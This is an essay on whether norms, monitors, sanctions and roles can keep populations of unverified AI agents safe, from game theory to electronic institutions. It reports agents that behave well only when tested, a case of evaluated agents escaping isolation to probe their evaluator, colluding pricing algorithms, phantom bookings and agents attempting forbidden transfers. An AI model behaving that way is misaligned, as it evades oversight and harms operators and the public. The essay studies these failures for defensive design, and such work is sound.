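# Can norms, monitors and sanctions make a population of unverified AI agents safe?

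## What does it mean to make AI agents safe through institutions?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a task by choosing and taking actions, such as placing orders, editing code, sending messages or moving money. Today a large language model usually makes the choices. Most research on the safety of these systems seeks individual alignment, which means that an agent's own aims and dispositions are those its developers and users intend. Other researchers draw on economics, law and political science to study whether an institution can keep the conduct of a group of agents safe even where nobody knows what each agent is aiming at. An institution here means the rules, roles, monitors and enforcement procedures that govern the group from outside any one agent.

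Suppose a thousand manufacturers buy steel on one online exchange, and each firm sends an AI purchasing agent to do the bidding. Each firm is its agent's principal, the party the agent acts for. The company that operates the exchange sees bids, messages and payments, but not the agents' models or the instructions the firms gave them. To the operator, all thousand agents are unverified, meaning that any of them may be aligned but the operator cannot confirm which are.

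The operator can still write norms, which are rules stating what an agent must, may or must not do in given circumstances. For example, a norm might forbid agents to bid without funds or to send more than sixty price queries a minute. The operator can have the order log watched by a monitor, which is a person, a program or another model that observes behaviour and reports suspected violations. It can attach a sanction to a breach, such as a fine, a week's suspension or a loss of reputation. It can also assign roles, which are positions whose duties, permissions and powers apply to whoever fills them. An auditor, for example, may read every order but place none. Most of this has to exist before trading opens. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) points out that agents trading with one another can make thousands of decisions in an instant, and that people will often be unable to supervise them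 in real time.

### Why the operator cannot simply test the agents

An obvious alternative to institutions is to test AI agents before admitting them to the population. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended.

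One problem is that an exam only samples behaviour. If an agent can recognise exams and keeps the norms only during them, it will produce the same results as an agent that keeps them everywhere, and further questions of the same kind will not separate the two. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalises this. Given a finite set of tests and a model that can adjust its behaviour to signs of testing, good conduct shows only that the model belongs to a class of policies that all pass, some aligned and some not. The result would not apply if the examiner could disguise the exam perfectly, but *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites benchmarks in which models can tell testing from deployment and behave accordingly.

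Even if a thousand agents each honestly passed an evaluation, we still wouldn't know what they would do together. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, describes a July 2026 case in which about 1,200 agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation were meant to work in isolation. They found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn about the system that was evaluating them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) summarises the general worry as "Alignment does not compose", meaning that agents that are each aligned may not be aligned as a group. The evidence for this is limited, because nobody had shown that the 1,200 agents were aligned to begin with, and the paper concedes the same about the agents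 in the studies it relies on.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented case in which three competing reservation systems in San Francisco learn to make phantom bookings so that their own users always get a table. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and fully booked restaurants end the evening with empty tables, even though each system did what its users wanted.

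### How a fine moves an equilibrium

Game theory can describe this kind of failure precisely. Suppose two purchasing agents, A and B, share a price-quote server with limited capacity. Each can limit its queries or flood the server. Each cell below lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B limits | B floods |
|---|---|---|
| A limits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A floods | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B limits, A earns 4 by flooding and 3 by limiting. If B floods, A earns 1 by flooding and 0 by limiting. So A does better by flooding whatever B does. The same holds for B, and they earn 1 each when they could have earned 3 each by both limiting. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual flooding is its only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its strategy alone. Agents can end up there even if both serve their principals faithfully. *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports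 that recent language models consistently choose the selfish action in one-off dilemmas, with or without extended reasoning.

Now the operator fines flooding by 2.

| | B limits | B floods |
|---|---|---|
| A limits | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A floods | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Limiting is now the better choice whatever the other agent does, so the equilibrium shifts to the top left. The operator has learned nothing about A or B. In the general rule given by Pierucci and colleagues, the institution replaces each agent's payoff *u* with *u − S*, where *S* is the sanction for departing from prescribed behaviour. If *S* is larger than the most any agent could gain by departing alone from the socially best outcome, that outcome becomes a Nash equilibrium. In this example, the most an agent could gain is 1, so any fine above 1 is enough.

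A fine of 2 deters flooding only if it is imposed often enough. If the agent is fined only four out of every ten times it floods, it loses 0.8 on average, which is less than it gains from flooding.

The rule makes the good outcome an equilibrium but does not remove the bad one. Suppose that an agent which limits alone gets −1 instead of 0, and that the fine is 1.5. Limiting is still the best reply to limiting (3 against 2.5), but flooding is the best reply to flooding (−0.5 against −1), so if two agents start out flooding, neither gains by stopping alone. *CoopEval* (2026) finds the same pattern in mechanisms such as reputation and contracts, which can make cooperation an equilibrium but leave universal defection as one too. The definition of equilibrium also covers only agents that change strategy alone, so it does not rule out two agents gaining by changing together.

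### Three positions on how much institutions can do

Researchers disagree about how much of the safety problem this sort of engineering can carry.

On the substitution view, institutions can make agents safe without knowledge of the agents' aims. Pierucci and colleagues argue this most directly: agents may keep any goals they like, even a preference for deception, because each agent's best course is to comply if the institution makes misconduct unprofitable in expectation. Their design is a public graph of standings, such as active, warned, fined and suspended, and the observable signals that move an agent from one standing to another. They point to a companion experiment with pricing agents in a simulated market.

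They argue that designing one institution is simpler than aligning *N* agents because it requires fewer checks. Verifying the agents means checking each one and then each pair, since two agents that are safe apart may not be safe together. There are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, or 499,500 for the thousand agents on the steel exchange. Verifying the institution means confirming once that its standings cover the behaviour that matters, that its transitions fire reliably, and that its sanctions exceed the gains from deviation. Each new agent must then be monitored, but requires no further verification. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) makes the related point that regulating a visible system of interactions may prove easier than aligning an opaque mind.

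The arithmetic is right, but the comparison makes the institution look better than it is. A thousand agents may run on a handful of models, so much of the individual checking would need to be done only a handful of times. A more serious problem is that checking the sanctions requires knowing something about the agents. How much an agent gains by deviating depends on what it values, and a fine that ruins a profit-seeker may not matter to an agent with some other goal. The operator therefore needs an upper bound on what any agent could gain, which requires some knowledge of the agents' aims, though far less than full knowledge. A good institution is also hard to find. Pierucci and colleagues concede that the search covers a combinatorially large space (*n* standings allow *n*² transitions, each with its own triggers and penalties) and that the best design varies from one domain to another.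 They also write that safety fine-tuning remains crucial, so even the chief advocates of substitution do not argue for a pure version of it.

On the complement view, institutions and alignment each cover for the other's failures. An aligned agent refrains from harmful acts that no norm foresaw or no monitor would catch. Institutions catch agents that passed alignment tests by pretending, and deal with harms that arise among well-meaning agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence: market design, baseline safety for every agent, monitoring and oversight, and outside regulation. Market design comes first, but they also require each participant to be individually aligned. In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues conclude that tests should evaluate the "model-in-institution" and not the model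 alone. They add that heavier punishment is not the goal.

Much here depends on the layers failing for largely unrelated reasons, a condition that Tomašev and colleagues state themselves. This is doubtful for the agents that matter most. An agent's skill at recognising tests may also help it recognise what a monitor can and cannot detect, and then both layers fail on the same agent. The steel exchange's operator also cannot confirm that an agent is individually aligned before admitting it. Testing can make admitted agents more likely to be aligned, but the other layers have to be strong enough to handle those that are not.

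On the insufficiency view, institutions fail unless agents already care about others or about the rules. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two firms whose agents build software together. A contract can forbid an agent to contribute nothing, but it cannot enforce high effort if nobody can observe effort, so self-interested agents choose low effort. The paper proves more generally that rules too coarse to distinguish every relevant situation cause a loss of welfare that no realistic mechanism can remove. It proposes using prosocial agents, which maximise their own payoff plus λ times the group's total. In the first table above, a λ greater than one half makes limiting the better choice whatever the other agent does, without a fine or a monitor.

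An older version of the view puts more weight on respect for norms than on concern about welfare. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) describe a robot that is rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. The robot knocks over a vase that appears in its path, while a human worker on the same terms walks around it because she understands that law and custom add unwritten terms to her contract. They conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment needs agents that can consult such outside norms for themselves.

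The insufficiency argument has two limits as an argument about safety. First, the loss that Huang and colleagues derive is a shortfall from the best attainable welfare, which is a safety problem only where it consists of serious damage. Second, the proposed remedy, prosocial agents, still depends on verification. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones unless each side can certify its character to the other. In their experiments, according to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), prosociality came from a system prompt telling the agents to maximise group welfare, but the operator of an exchange does not write its customers' prompts.

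### What will count as safe

The three positions are hard to compare unless "safe" means the same thing in each. Four tests will serve.

One is the rate of realised violations. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) distinguishes a violation attempt, in which an agent chooses a prohibited action, from a realised violation, in which the action takes effect. In experiments on an agent that may be tempted to send a confidential file to an outside specialist, a detailed rule in the agent's prompt and a program that checked each action against the original permission both resulted in no realised violations in 384 episodes. No agent tried the transfer under the written rule, but agents tried it in 51 episodes under the checking program, which stopped every attempt. Realised violations hurt people, but the attempts indicate how much depends on the program never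 failing. Zero in 384 is also statistically compatible with a true rate of nearly 0.8%, which could mean more than seven thousand breaches a day on an exchange with a million daily orders.

A violation rate gives every breach equal weight, so worst-case harm needs a separate test. An exchange could stop 999 floods in a thousand and still lose all its money because one agent emptied the settlement account. The harm may also spread well beyond the parties. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) gives the example of a mistake in a decentralised, AI-run power grid that causes a widespread blackout. The test should cover the largest damage that one missed violation, or several coordinated ones, could do, and whether anyone could undo it.

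The third test is how much useful work the institution preserves, since an exchange that rejects every order has no violations. Abdullah X measures this as compliant completion, the share of tasks finished without a realised violation. That share was 86.5% with no institution and 95.6% with the checking program. In 44 of the 51 episodes where the program blocked an agent, the agent then finished the task by a permitted route. Safety did not reduce output, at least in that small and tightly structured setting.

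The hardest test of a result is whether it still holds once agents adapt to the rules. Trivedi and colleagues argue that a fixed benchmark cannot measure this, because people, organisations and other AI systems all change their behaviour in response to any deployment. Törnberg describes how agents and their operators might adapt. Agents that earn credits by reviewing one another's work may write superficial reviews, and an operator can copy or replace an agent whose reputation has suffered. Little of the experimental evidence covers such adaptation. The file-transfer episodes that Abdullah X ran last at most six actions each and leave out coalitions and long-run change, so their zeros are poor evidence of how an agent would behave in its hundredth week on the exchange.

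## How does a computer system state, monitor and enforce a norm?

Computer scientists were designing institutions for artificial agents, at first robots, long before language models existed. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) mentions a project to put about a hundred mobile robots into a planned building at Stanford, with members of the department each programming their own. No single person could program all the robots, and robots that negotiated at every crossing would spend most of their time negotiating. The paper instead proposes social laws, which are restrictions on what every agent may do, fixed before the agents run. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, no two robots collide head-on, and they need neither messages nor a central controller.

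### Laws fixed at design time

A traffic law for robots can prevent every collision but make journeys needlessly long. Shoham and Tennenholtz first consider a law that makes every robot on a grid with *n* rows and *n* columns follow one snaking circuit through all the nodes. On a 100 × 100 grid, a robot may then travel almost 10,000 steps to reach the node next to it. Their better law sets up one-way streets, gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrived first, and prescribes a route inside each block. It works only if the robots can sense their immediate neighbours and are few relative to the size of the grid. Under this law, a journey that would take *n* steps on an empty grid takes roughly 3*n* on a large shared one, and each programmer still decides which places the robot visits and in what order.

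In the general model, a law is a list of actions, each paired with a condition under which no agent may take it. A law is useful if an agent in any state that matters can always find a legal plan to reach any other such state, whatever the other agents lawfully do. A law can fail by banning too little, so that other agents can disrupt the plan, or by banning so much that no legal plan exists.

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete, so a computer can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method finds a useful one quickly in every case. Bans interact, because an action may have its intended effect only if the law forbids some other action. With 60 possible bans, there are 2⁶⁰ candidate laws, more than a quintillion. However, the designer has to solve the problem only once, and it becomes tractable if an agent's state splits into components, such as location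 and arm position, that each depend on only a few laws.

*Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 2000) studies minimality and simplicity as criteria for choosing among useful laws when several may exist. *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (Shi and Naumov, 2025) illustrates minimality with three factories that must each dump waste into a river once every three days. The fish die if all three dump on the same day. Giving each factory its own day takes six bans, but three are enough because the law only has to ban one factory from dumping each day.

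A single ban does not guarantee that the fish survive, but it can ensure that at least one factory is responsible if they die. Suppose the law's only ban is on factory A dumping on day one. If all three factories dump that day, A is responsible because it broke the law. If all three dump on day two or three, B and C are both responsible, because either could have saved the fish by dumping on day one. Finding the smallest law of either kind is NP-hard (at least as hard as any NP-complete problem), but Shi and Naumov show how to approximate it efficiently.

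The guarantees about collisions and fish hold only if every agent obeys the laws. Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that every agent does, and end by asking how vulnerable such a society would be to rogue agents. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (1996) objects that an agent might do better by breaking a law that all the others keep. Tennenholtz (1998) concedes that some laws may be irrational for agents with different designers, like those on the steel exchange.

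Recent work on social laws still assumes that every agent obeys them. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) extends social laws to settings where actions have uncertain results. It measures what fraction of an agent's solo earnings the agent is sure to keep when all agents share the world and obey the law. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) describes unconditional obedience as the field's basic assumption and relaxing it as an urgent problem.

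### The parts of a norm

Research on normative multi-agent systems treats a norm as an explicit object in the system, which agents can read, follow or break. Because agents can break it, the norm usually has to cover what happens after a breach.

The political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom devised a grammar for taking such statements apart. Its name, ADICO, lists five elements: attributes (who the statement applies to), deontic (must, may or must not), aim (the action), conditions (when and where) and "or else" (the sanction). A payment norm for the steel exchange might read:

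> A buyer agent (A) must (D) pay the contract price (I) within one hour of the contract's announcement (C), or else the exchange fines it a tenth of the price (O).

Crawford and Ostrom call a statement a "rule" only if it has all five elements, and a "norm" if it lacks only the last. Computer scientists generally call both "norms".

A program needs something stricter than a sentence. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, write a conditional norm as four items: a triggering condition, an obligation or prohibition, a deadline and a sanction. The payment norm becomes:

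`(contractAnnounced; O(pricePaid); hourPassed; fineTenth)`

The O marks an obligation, and an F would mark a prohibition. The norm takes effect when its condition becomes true and stays in force until the agent complies, the agent violates it or the deadline arrives. A payment must be made by the deadline, while a prohibition ends at the deadline. The notation does not specify who must act, which Dell'Anna and colleagues leave implicit in their examples. On an exchange with a thousand agents, the system has to record who must act.

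The payment norm is a regulative norm, meaning that it constrains behaviour. It depends on a constitutive norm, one that defines what counts as what, because "contract" has no meaning to a computer until a rule defines it. In this case, a message from the exchange's trade manager naming a buyer, a seller and a price counts as a contract. Errors in such a definition can cause harm even if every agent behaves perfectly. For example, if the software counts a repeated announcement as a second contract, an honest buyer owes twice.

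*Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* (Johnson, 2026) takes the distinction between constitutive and regulative norms from Boella and van der Torre and builds both into a knowledge base that agents share. A constitutive norm counts an entry as validated knowledge once it passes review. A regulative norm bars marketing agents from receiving entries whose contributors opted out of marketing. In a test on synthetic data, filtering by the regulative norms removed the 78 of 158 notifications that broke a policy and kept the other 80. When Johnson dropped the review condition in another test, 40 of 189 notifications pointed to unreviewed material. The filter met its specification, but it relies on agents to declare their purpose truthfully, so a marketing agent that declared itself scientific would pass the marketing check.

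### Blocking a breach or answering it

A system can apply a regulative norm by regimentation, which makes the forbidden action impossible, or by enforcement, which leaves the action possible but detects it and attaches a consequence. Dell'Anna and colleagues represent a system as a map of all the paths its history could take. Regimentation removes the bad paths from the map, while a sanction keeps them and attaches a penalty.

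Regimentation works only if the forbidden act must pass through something the institution controls, and the institution can recognise the act before it takes effect. It does not depend on the agent's motives. It equally blocks an agent that wants to bid without funds, an agent that has misread the rule and an agent with a software fault.

Enforcement requires a monitor that detects the breach, a way to tie the breach to the right agent, and a sanction that matters to that agent. Dell'Anna and colleagues assume perfect monitors, but real monitors miss some breaches. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, observes that sanctions "bite only insofar as agents value what the institution controls".

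Ghoroghi also points out that regimentation can block a command but can't guarantee a physical result. A building's control system can refuse a command that its model predicts would overheat a room, but the room can still overheat if the weather changes or the model is wrong. The system therefore needs a safe fallback for when it refuses a command, and it has to keep measuring the temperature after it permits one.

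### An auction house in software

The most complete attempt to build such an institution came from researchers centred on Barcelona, who modelled theirs on the Spanish fish market. Sellers there deliver their catch and buyers register before anyone trades, and payment follows the auction. *Communicating Open Systems* (d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, 2012) calls the software counterpart an electronic institution. It consists of scenes, which are meetings with a fixed protocol, and a network of permitted movements between them. Agents interact only by sending messages, but many actions that matter to an institution can be performed this way because they are announcements. For example, a buyer at an auction commits to a price by calling out, and people can play chess by post.

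A designer begins with ISLANDER, a graphical tool for writing the specification. Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, in *An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions*, use it to specify a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both submit offers and a trade manager matches them. The specification has the following parts:

- **Roles.** Outside agents enter as traders and later become buyers or sellers. Only the institution's own staff software can be the trade manager, and no agent can be both trader and trade manager.
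- **Scenes.** Traders register their interests in a meeting room, and trading takes place in a trade room. Many trade rooms can run at once.
- **Permitted messages.** Each scene is a diagram of states joined by arrows, and each arrow carries a message template or a time limit. In the trade room, buyers may send demands and sellers may send offers until time runs out. After that the only permitted message is the trade manager's announcement of the contracts.
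- **Transitions.** These govern movement between scenes according to role. Some wait until a whole group is ready and others let each agent choose where to go.

The diagram also specifies when agents may leave. A buyer can leave the trade room before bidding starts or after the contracts are issued, but not in between.

ISLANDER then checks the specification for errors. Every element it refers to must exist. No agent may get stuck, and all agents must be able to reach the exit. Every protocol must be able to run from its start to an end. Finally, agents must be able to fulfil their duties. For example, if a rule obliges buyers to pay in a payment scene, they must be able to reach that scene. Otherwise, an error in the diagram could make every buyer default. These checks don't show whether the market will work well, so designers also simulate it with different populations of agents before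 they open it.

AMELI is a program that can run any institution specified in ISLANDER. Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004), in *AMELI*, designed it on the assumption that agents are self-interested, come from different developers and may not follow the rules. The agents never communicate with one another directly. Each sends and receives all its messages through a governor, which is part of AMELI, and the only requirement for an agent is that it can open a connection to its governor. Other components, which outside agents cannot contact, manage the institution as a whole, each scene and each transition.

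### A buyer that does not pay

Suppose the steel exchange runs on AMELI, with a payment scene added after the trade room. A buyer might move through it as follows.

1. The institution manager admits the agent as a trader and connects it to a governor.
2. In the meeting room, the agent registers an interest in steel coil. Once enough traders want to deal in coil, the trade manager opens a trade room.
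3. The transition manager confirms that the agent may enter and passes it through as a buyer.
4. The agent bids for 0 tonnes at €18. The governor forwards the bid to the scene manager, which finds that it breaks a constraint, and the governor tells the agent that the action failed. No other trader receives the bid. (Esteva and colleagues show an AMELI log in which a buyer called BIGWire makes this very mistake.)
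5. The agent bids for 40 tonnes at €600 a tonne. This bid fits the protocol, so it takes effect.
6. Time runs out. The trade manager matches the offers and announces a contract for €24,000. In the buyer's governor, a rule fires that adds a duty to pay to the agent's list of obligations.
7. An hour passes and the agent has not paid.

Regimentation worked up to the sixth step but now fails, because a governor can block a message that an agent should not send but cannot make the agent send one that it should. Esteva and colleagues write that a governor in AMELI removes a duty once the agent fulfils it, but they give no deadline for paying a debt and no penalty for leaving it unpaid.

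A later language supplies the missing part. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, extend an existing programming language for norms so that sanctions have rules of their own. Adapted from their example, the exchange's rules could look like this:

```
norm pay: contract(Buyer, Price)
  -> obligation(Buyer, true, paid(Buyer, Price), '1 hour')
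     if unfulfilled: late(Buyer, Price) .

sanction-rule late(B, P): not emergency(B)
  -> sanction(B, fine(P * 0.1)) .

norm collect: sanction(B, fine(X))
  -> obligation(clerk, true, apply_fine(B, X), '1 minute')
     if unfulfilled: idle .

sanction-rule idle -> sanction(clerk, remove_from_system) .
```

At the deadline the buyer's obligation changes from active to unfulfilled, which triggers the rule named `late`. The rule checks whether the buyer has a recognised emergency, finds none and creates a fine of €2,400. The fine is only a database entry at this point, but it triggers a second norm, which gives a clerk agent one minute to collect the money, for instance from a deposit the buyer paid on admission. If the clerk does nothing, the last rule orders the clerk's removal, which another part of the system must then carry out.

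Designers can also set up an institution so that the duty to pay hardly needs enforcing. At the fish auction in Blanes, on the Catalan coast, buyers must pay before taking their fish. A buyer can still leave without paying, but gets no fish. The steel exchange could likewise release steel only on payment, although a seller whose buyer didn't pay would still lose a sale and some time.

### What a sanction can take or give

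Yan and colleagues define a sanction as a negative or positive reaction to breaking or keeping a norm, so rewards count as well as fines. They also distinguish enforcement by a central authority, by other agents and by the agent on itself. Most of the possibilities for the exchange fit into a small table.

| Kind of sanction | Imposed by the exchange | Imposed by other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Takes a fine from the buyer's deposit | Sellers quote the buyer higher prices |
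| Reputational | Publishes the missed payment | Sellers warn one another |
| Exclusion | Suspends the buyer for a week | Sellers refuse to deal with it |
| Reward | Lowers fees for prompt payers | Sellers offer prompt payers better terms |

Central sanctions are predictable, and the operator can check in advance that they follow from the rules. But Yan and colleagues argue that a single authority becomes impractical in large, widely distributed systems. Trading partners often learn of a bad delivery or a late payment before any authority does.

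When agents sanction their peers, they punish whatever is bad for themselves, which may not be what the norms forbid. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, cite Boyd and Richerson's finding that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in a group, whatever its other effects. They also describe experiments by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and answered any price cut with a temporary price war. This peer enforcement was effective, but customers paid higher prices as a result. An operator who relies on peer sanctions therefore has to monitor which behaviour the agents are enforcing.

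In the process that Yan and colleagues adopt, one component detects conduct that a norm covers, another judges it and selects a sanction, and a third applies the sanction. A fourth then monitors the agent to find out whether the sanction had any effect, and a fifth uses that record to revise the norms and sanctions. For example, if buyers who have paid a 10% fine continue to pay late, the sanction or the deadline may be wrong.

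### Changing a norm that fails

Dell'Anna and colleagues sort revisions of norms by their effect on what agents may do. A relaxation permits everything the old norms permitted and more, a strengthening permits less, and any other change is an alteration. In one of their examples, driving faster than 15 km/h on a 10 km road carries a €10,000 fine. The designer also wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on the road. At 15 km/h the trip takes 40 minutes, so every car that obeys the speed limit exceeds the designer's time limit.

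They suggest several relaxations. A limit of 20 km/h makes a 30-minute trip possible. If the old limit applies only to the first half of the road, that half takes 20 minutes, leaving 15 for the rest, which is enough at 20 km/h. Applying the old limit only in heavy traffic helps when the road is quiet, but in heavy traffic a car that obeys the limit still takes 40 minutes.

They also suggest keeping the limit and cutting the fine to €5, so that more cars break it. That may improve the average trip, but the cars that keep to the limit are still late. The operator also can no longer use the violation rate to detect trouble.

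If a norm is too weak, the designer can widen its condition, for example by extending a speed limit to the surrounding streets if cars accelerate noisily as soon as they leave the road. The designer can also alter a norm, for example by reversing which of two cars has to wait at a narrow stretch. The effects of an alteration are hard to predict because the new norm permits some of what the old one forbade and forbids some of what the old one permitted.

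A computer could in principle make such revisions itself from records of good and bad behaviour. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) proves that creating and revising norms this way are both NP-complete, so the difficulty that Shoham and Tennenholtz found at design time also arises while the system is running.

### Ostrom's principles as program code

Revising norms also requires deciding who may change which rules. Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems, distinguished three levels of rules. First-level rules govern daily action, second-level rules govern how people change the first level, and constitutional rules govern the second level. Ghoroghi applies these levels to a building where software agents act for tenants and owners. The permitted temperature range is a first-level rule. A second-level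 rule may let a tenant's agent relax it by up to one degree, and a constitutional rule limits that power. He proposes making a rule hard to amend if the worst harm from letting those present change it, which often falls on people who are absent, exceeds the worst harm from rigidity.

Ostrom also identified eight features of communities whose institutions lasted. These communities have clear boundaries around the resource and its users, and rules that suit local conditions. People affected by the rules can help change them. Monitors answer to the users, sanctions start small and grow with repeated offences, and disputes are easy to resolve. Outside authorities respect the group's right to organise itself, and large systems are built in layers.

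According to Ghoroghi, Pitt and colleagues (2012) showed that designers can write these principles as logical axioms and implement them in electronic institutions. A program can then apply the axioms as rules to the agents' messages and work out which rights and duties each agent currently has.

The overloaded price-quote server is a shared resource of this kind and can illustrate the translation. A boundary becomes a constitutive norm under which only a request from an admitted member counts as valid. For collective choice, the exchange needs a voting scene and a norm that the winning quota counts as the new limit. For graduated sanctions, it needs a count of each agent's floods, with a warning after the first, a fine after the second and a suspension after the third. An appeal is a message that halts the sanction until someone rules on the appeal.

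A working program shows that the principles are precise enough to execute, but not that they will have the effect they had among fishermen and farmers, who often depended on the same resource for generations. A purchasing agent that will soon be shut down has no such interest in the server's future unless its principal gives it one.

### What changed with language models

AMELI never inspected an agent's reasoning, so a language-model agent can connect to a governor as easily as any other program. But much of the older research on norms placed them inside the agent, which was possible because the researchers had built the agents. In one design that Yan and colleagues review, agents had obligations as well as desires, and a fixed order of priority between them. Another deleted forbidden actions from the agent's options before it chose.

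The operator of a population of unverified AI agents has not built them. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) contrasts classic agents, which run on explicitly programmed beliefs, goals and plans, with language models, whose knowledge is spread through billions of numerical weights. A designer could add a rule to an older knowledge-based system, find it there later and trace its use. This is not possible with a language model. A norm in the prompt affects the model's answers in that session but does not change the model, while retraining is expensive and changes other things too. The operator can confirm that an agent received a norm, but not that the agent will follow it.

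Norms and messages are now often written in ordinary language as well. A norm such as "do not overload the shared server" covers tricks that a limit of sixty queries a minute does not, but someone has to decide what counts as overloading. Bădică and colleagues note that formal agent languages existed partly to avoid misunderstandings. AMELI could reject a bid for 0 tonnes because quantity and price were separate fields with a rule attached. If a buyer writes "we could probably take forty at around six hundred, if head office agrees", software, possibly another language model, has to judge whether that is a bid.

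Designers can avoid some of this by keeping the consequential step formal. Agents can haggle in prose, but a bid takes effect only if the agent fills in a quantity and a price. The system can then check the bid as exactly as it could in 2004, but this check does not cover the prose, where two buyers could agree not to bid against each other.

The assumption that sanctions work is the hardest to carry over to language models. Researchers on normative systems usually know that a fine matters to their agents, because they wrote the agents to maximise a payoff. Anagnou and Salge argue that we may not know how sanctions affect language models, and that much current research avoids the question by using the prompt to give the agent something to lose. If fines deter an agent that was told to maximise profit, that reveals little about whether they would deter an agent with other instructions.

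They propose behavioural tests. An agent has a stake in something if it acts differently when that thing is under threat, and a group's habit depends on sanctions if the habit disappears when the experimenter removes them. The exchange could suspend its late-payment fine for a month and count the late payments. If the number rises, the fine was deterring some late payments. If it doesn't change, the agents may be paying on time out of a habit from training. That habit is welcome while it lasts, but the result gives the operator no evidence that the fine would restrain an agent without the habit.

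## Do roles and internal review make a group of agents safer than its members?

Even without fines, roles can limit what an unverified agent does. In most companies, the employee who enters a payment cannot also release it, so theft takes a second person's help or carelessness. The company gets this protection without finding out which employees are honest. The question is whether dividing roles also protects a team of AI agents.

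### Describing an organisation without describing its agents

Researchers on multi-agent systems developed ways to specify such arrangements two decades ago. Ferber, Gutknecht and Michel (2003), in *From Agents to Organizations*, proposed a minimal model called AGR, for agent, group and role. An agent is anything that acts and communicates, a group is a set of agents, and a role is an agent's function within a group. An agent can hold several roles and belong to several groups, but it can communicate only with members of its own groups. The model assumes nothing about the agents' cognitive abilities, so an agent can be a language model or a ten-line script.

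AGR covers positions and channels of communication but not duties. MOISE+, which Jomi Hübner, Jaime Sichman and Olivier Boissier published in 2002, adds duties. Its structural part lists the roles and groups and specifies which roles one agent may combine. Its functional part breaks a shared goal into smaller goals and bundles these into missions. A third part links the other two by specifying which missions each role must or may take on.

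OperA, which Virginia Dignum developed in 2004, separates the organisation's requirements from the design of the agents. The organisational model defines what each role must achieve and which norms apply to it. An agent that joins agrees to a contract on how it will fill its role, and to further contracts on its dealings with other members. An operator can therefore write the requirements before knowing which agents will apply. This suits an exchange whose customers send their own agents.

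### One payment, three roles

Suppose the steel exchange collects buyers' money and pays it out to sellers, and three AI agents handle the payments. The proposer drafts a payment of €24,000 to a seller's account. The approver compares the draft with the contract and with the account the seller registered, then releases or rejects it. The auditor cannot draft, release or reject payments, but it reads the bank statement every night and tells the human treasurer about any payment without a matching contract.

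In AGR, the proposer and approver would share a payments group. The auditor would share a group only with the treasurer, so the proposer would have no channel for persuading the auditor. In MOISE+, the designer would bar any agent from being both proposer and approver, and would split the goal "seller paid" into drafting, checking, releasing and reconciling. In OperA, the exchange could define the approver's role as releasing only payments that match a contract, and let an outside vendor supply the agent.

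A specification does not by itself prevent agents from violating it. To enforce it, the bank connection must reject any release command that does not come from the approver, a method called regimentation. A proposer can then steal only if the approver fails.

Suppose one agent in a hundred is bad, and an honest approver misses a fifth of false payments. A bad proposer succeeds if the approver is also bad (1%) or is honest but misses the fraud (99% × 20%, or 19.8%). Its chance of success is therefore about 21%, compared with 100% if it could release its own payments. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from honest approvers missing the fraud, so a more careful approver would help much more than a more trustworthy one. This calculation also assumes that the two agents fail independently, which is doubtful if both run on the same model.

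### Twelve tasks for one agent or for a team

The most direct evidence on real teams is discouraging. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team of agents in different roles on twelve tasks.

Ten of the tasks went to a simulated consultancy. Each was based on a US federal enforcement action, so the profitable answer recommended conduct that real companies had paid penalties for. In one task, a bank wants to raise its lending profits and mentions that poorer and minority customers bring in the most revenue per dollar lent. The consultancy had managers, specialists such as a cost analyst, and interns who searched the web. They worked by email, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. The single agent received the same request and a list of roles, and had to simulate the discussion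 itself before writing its proposal.

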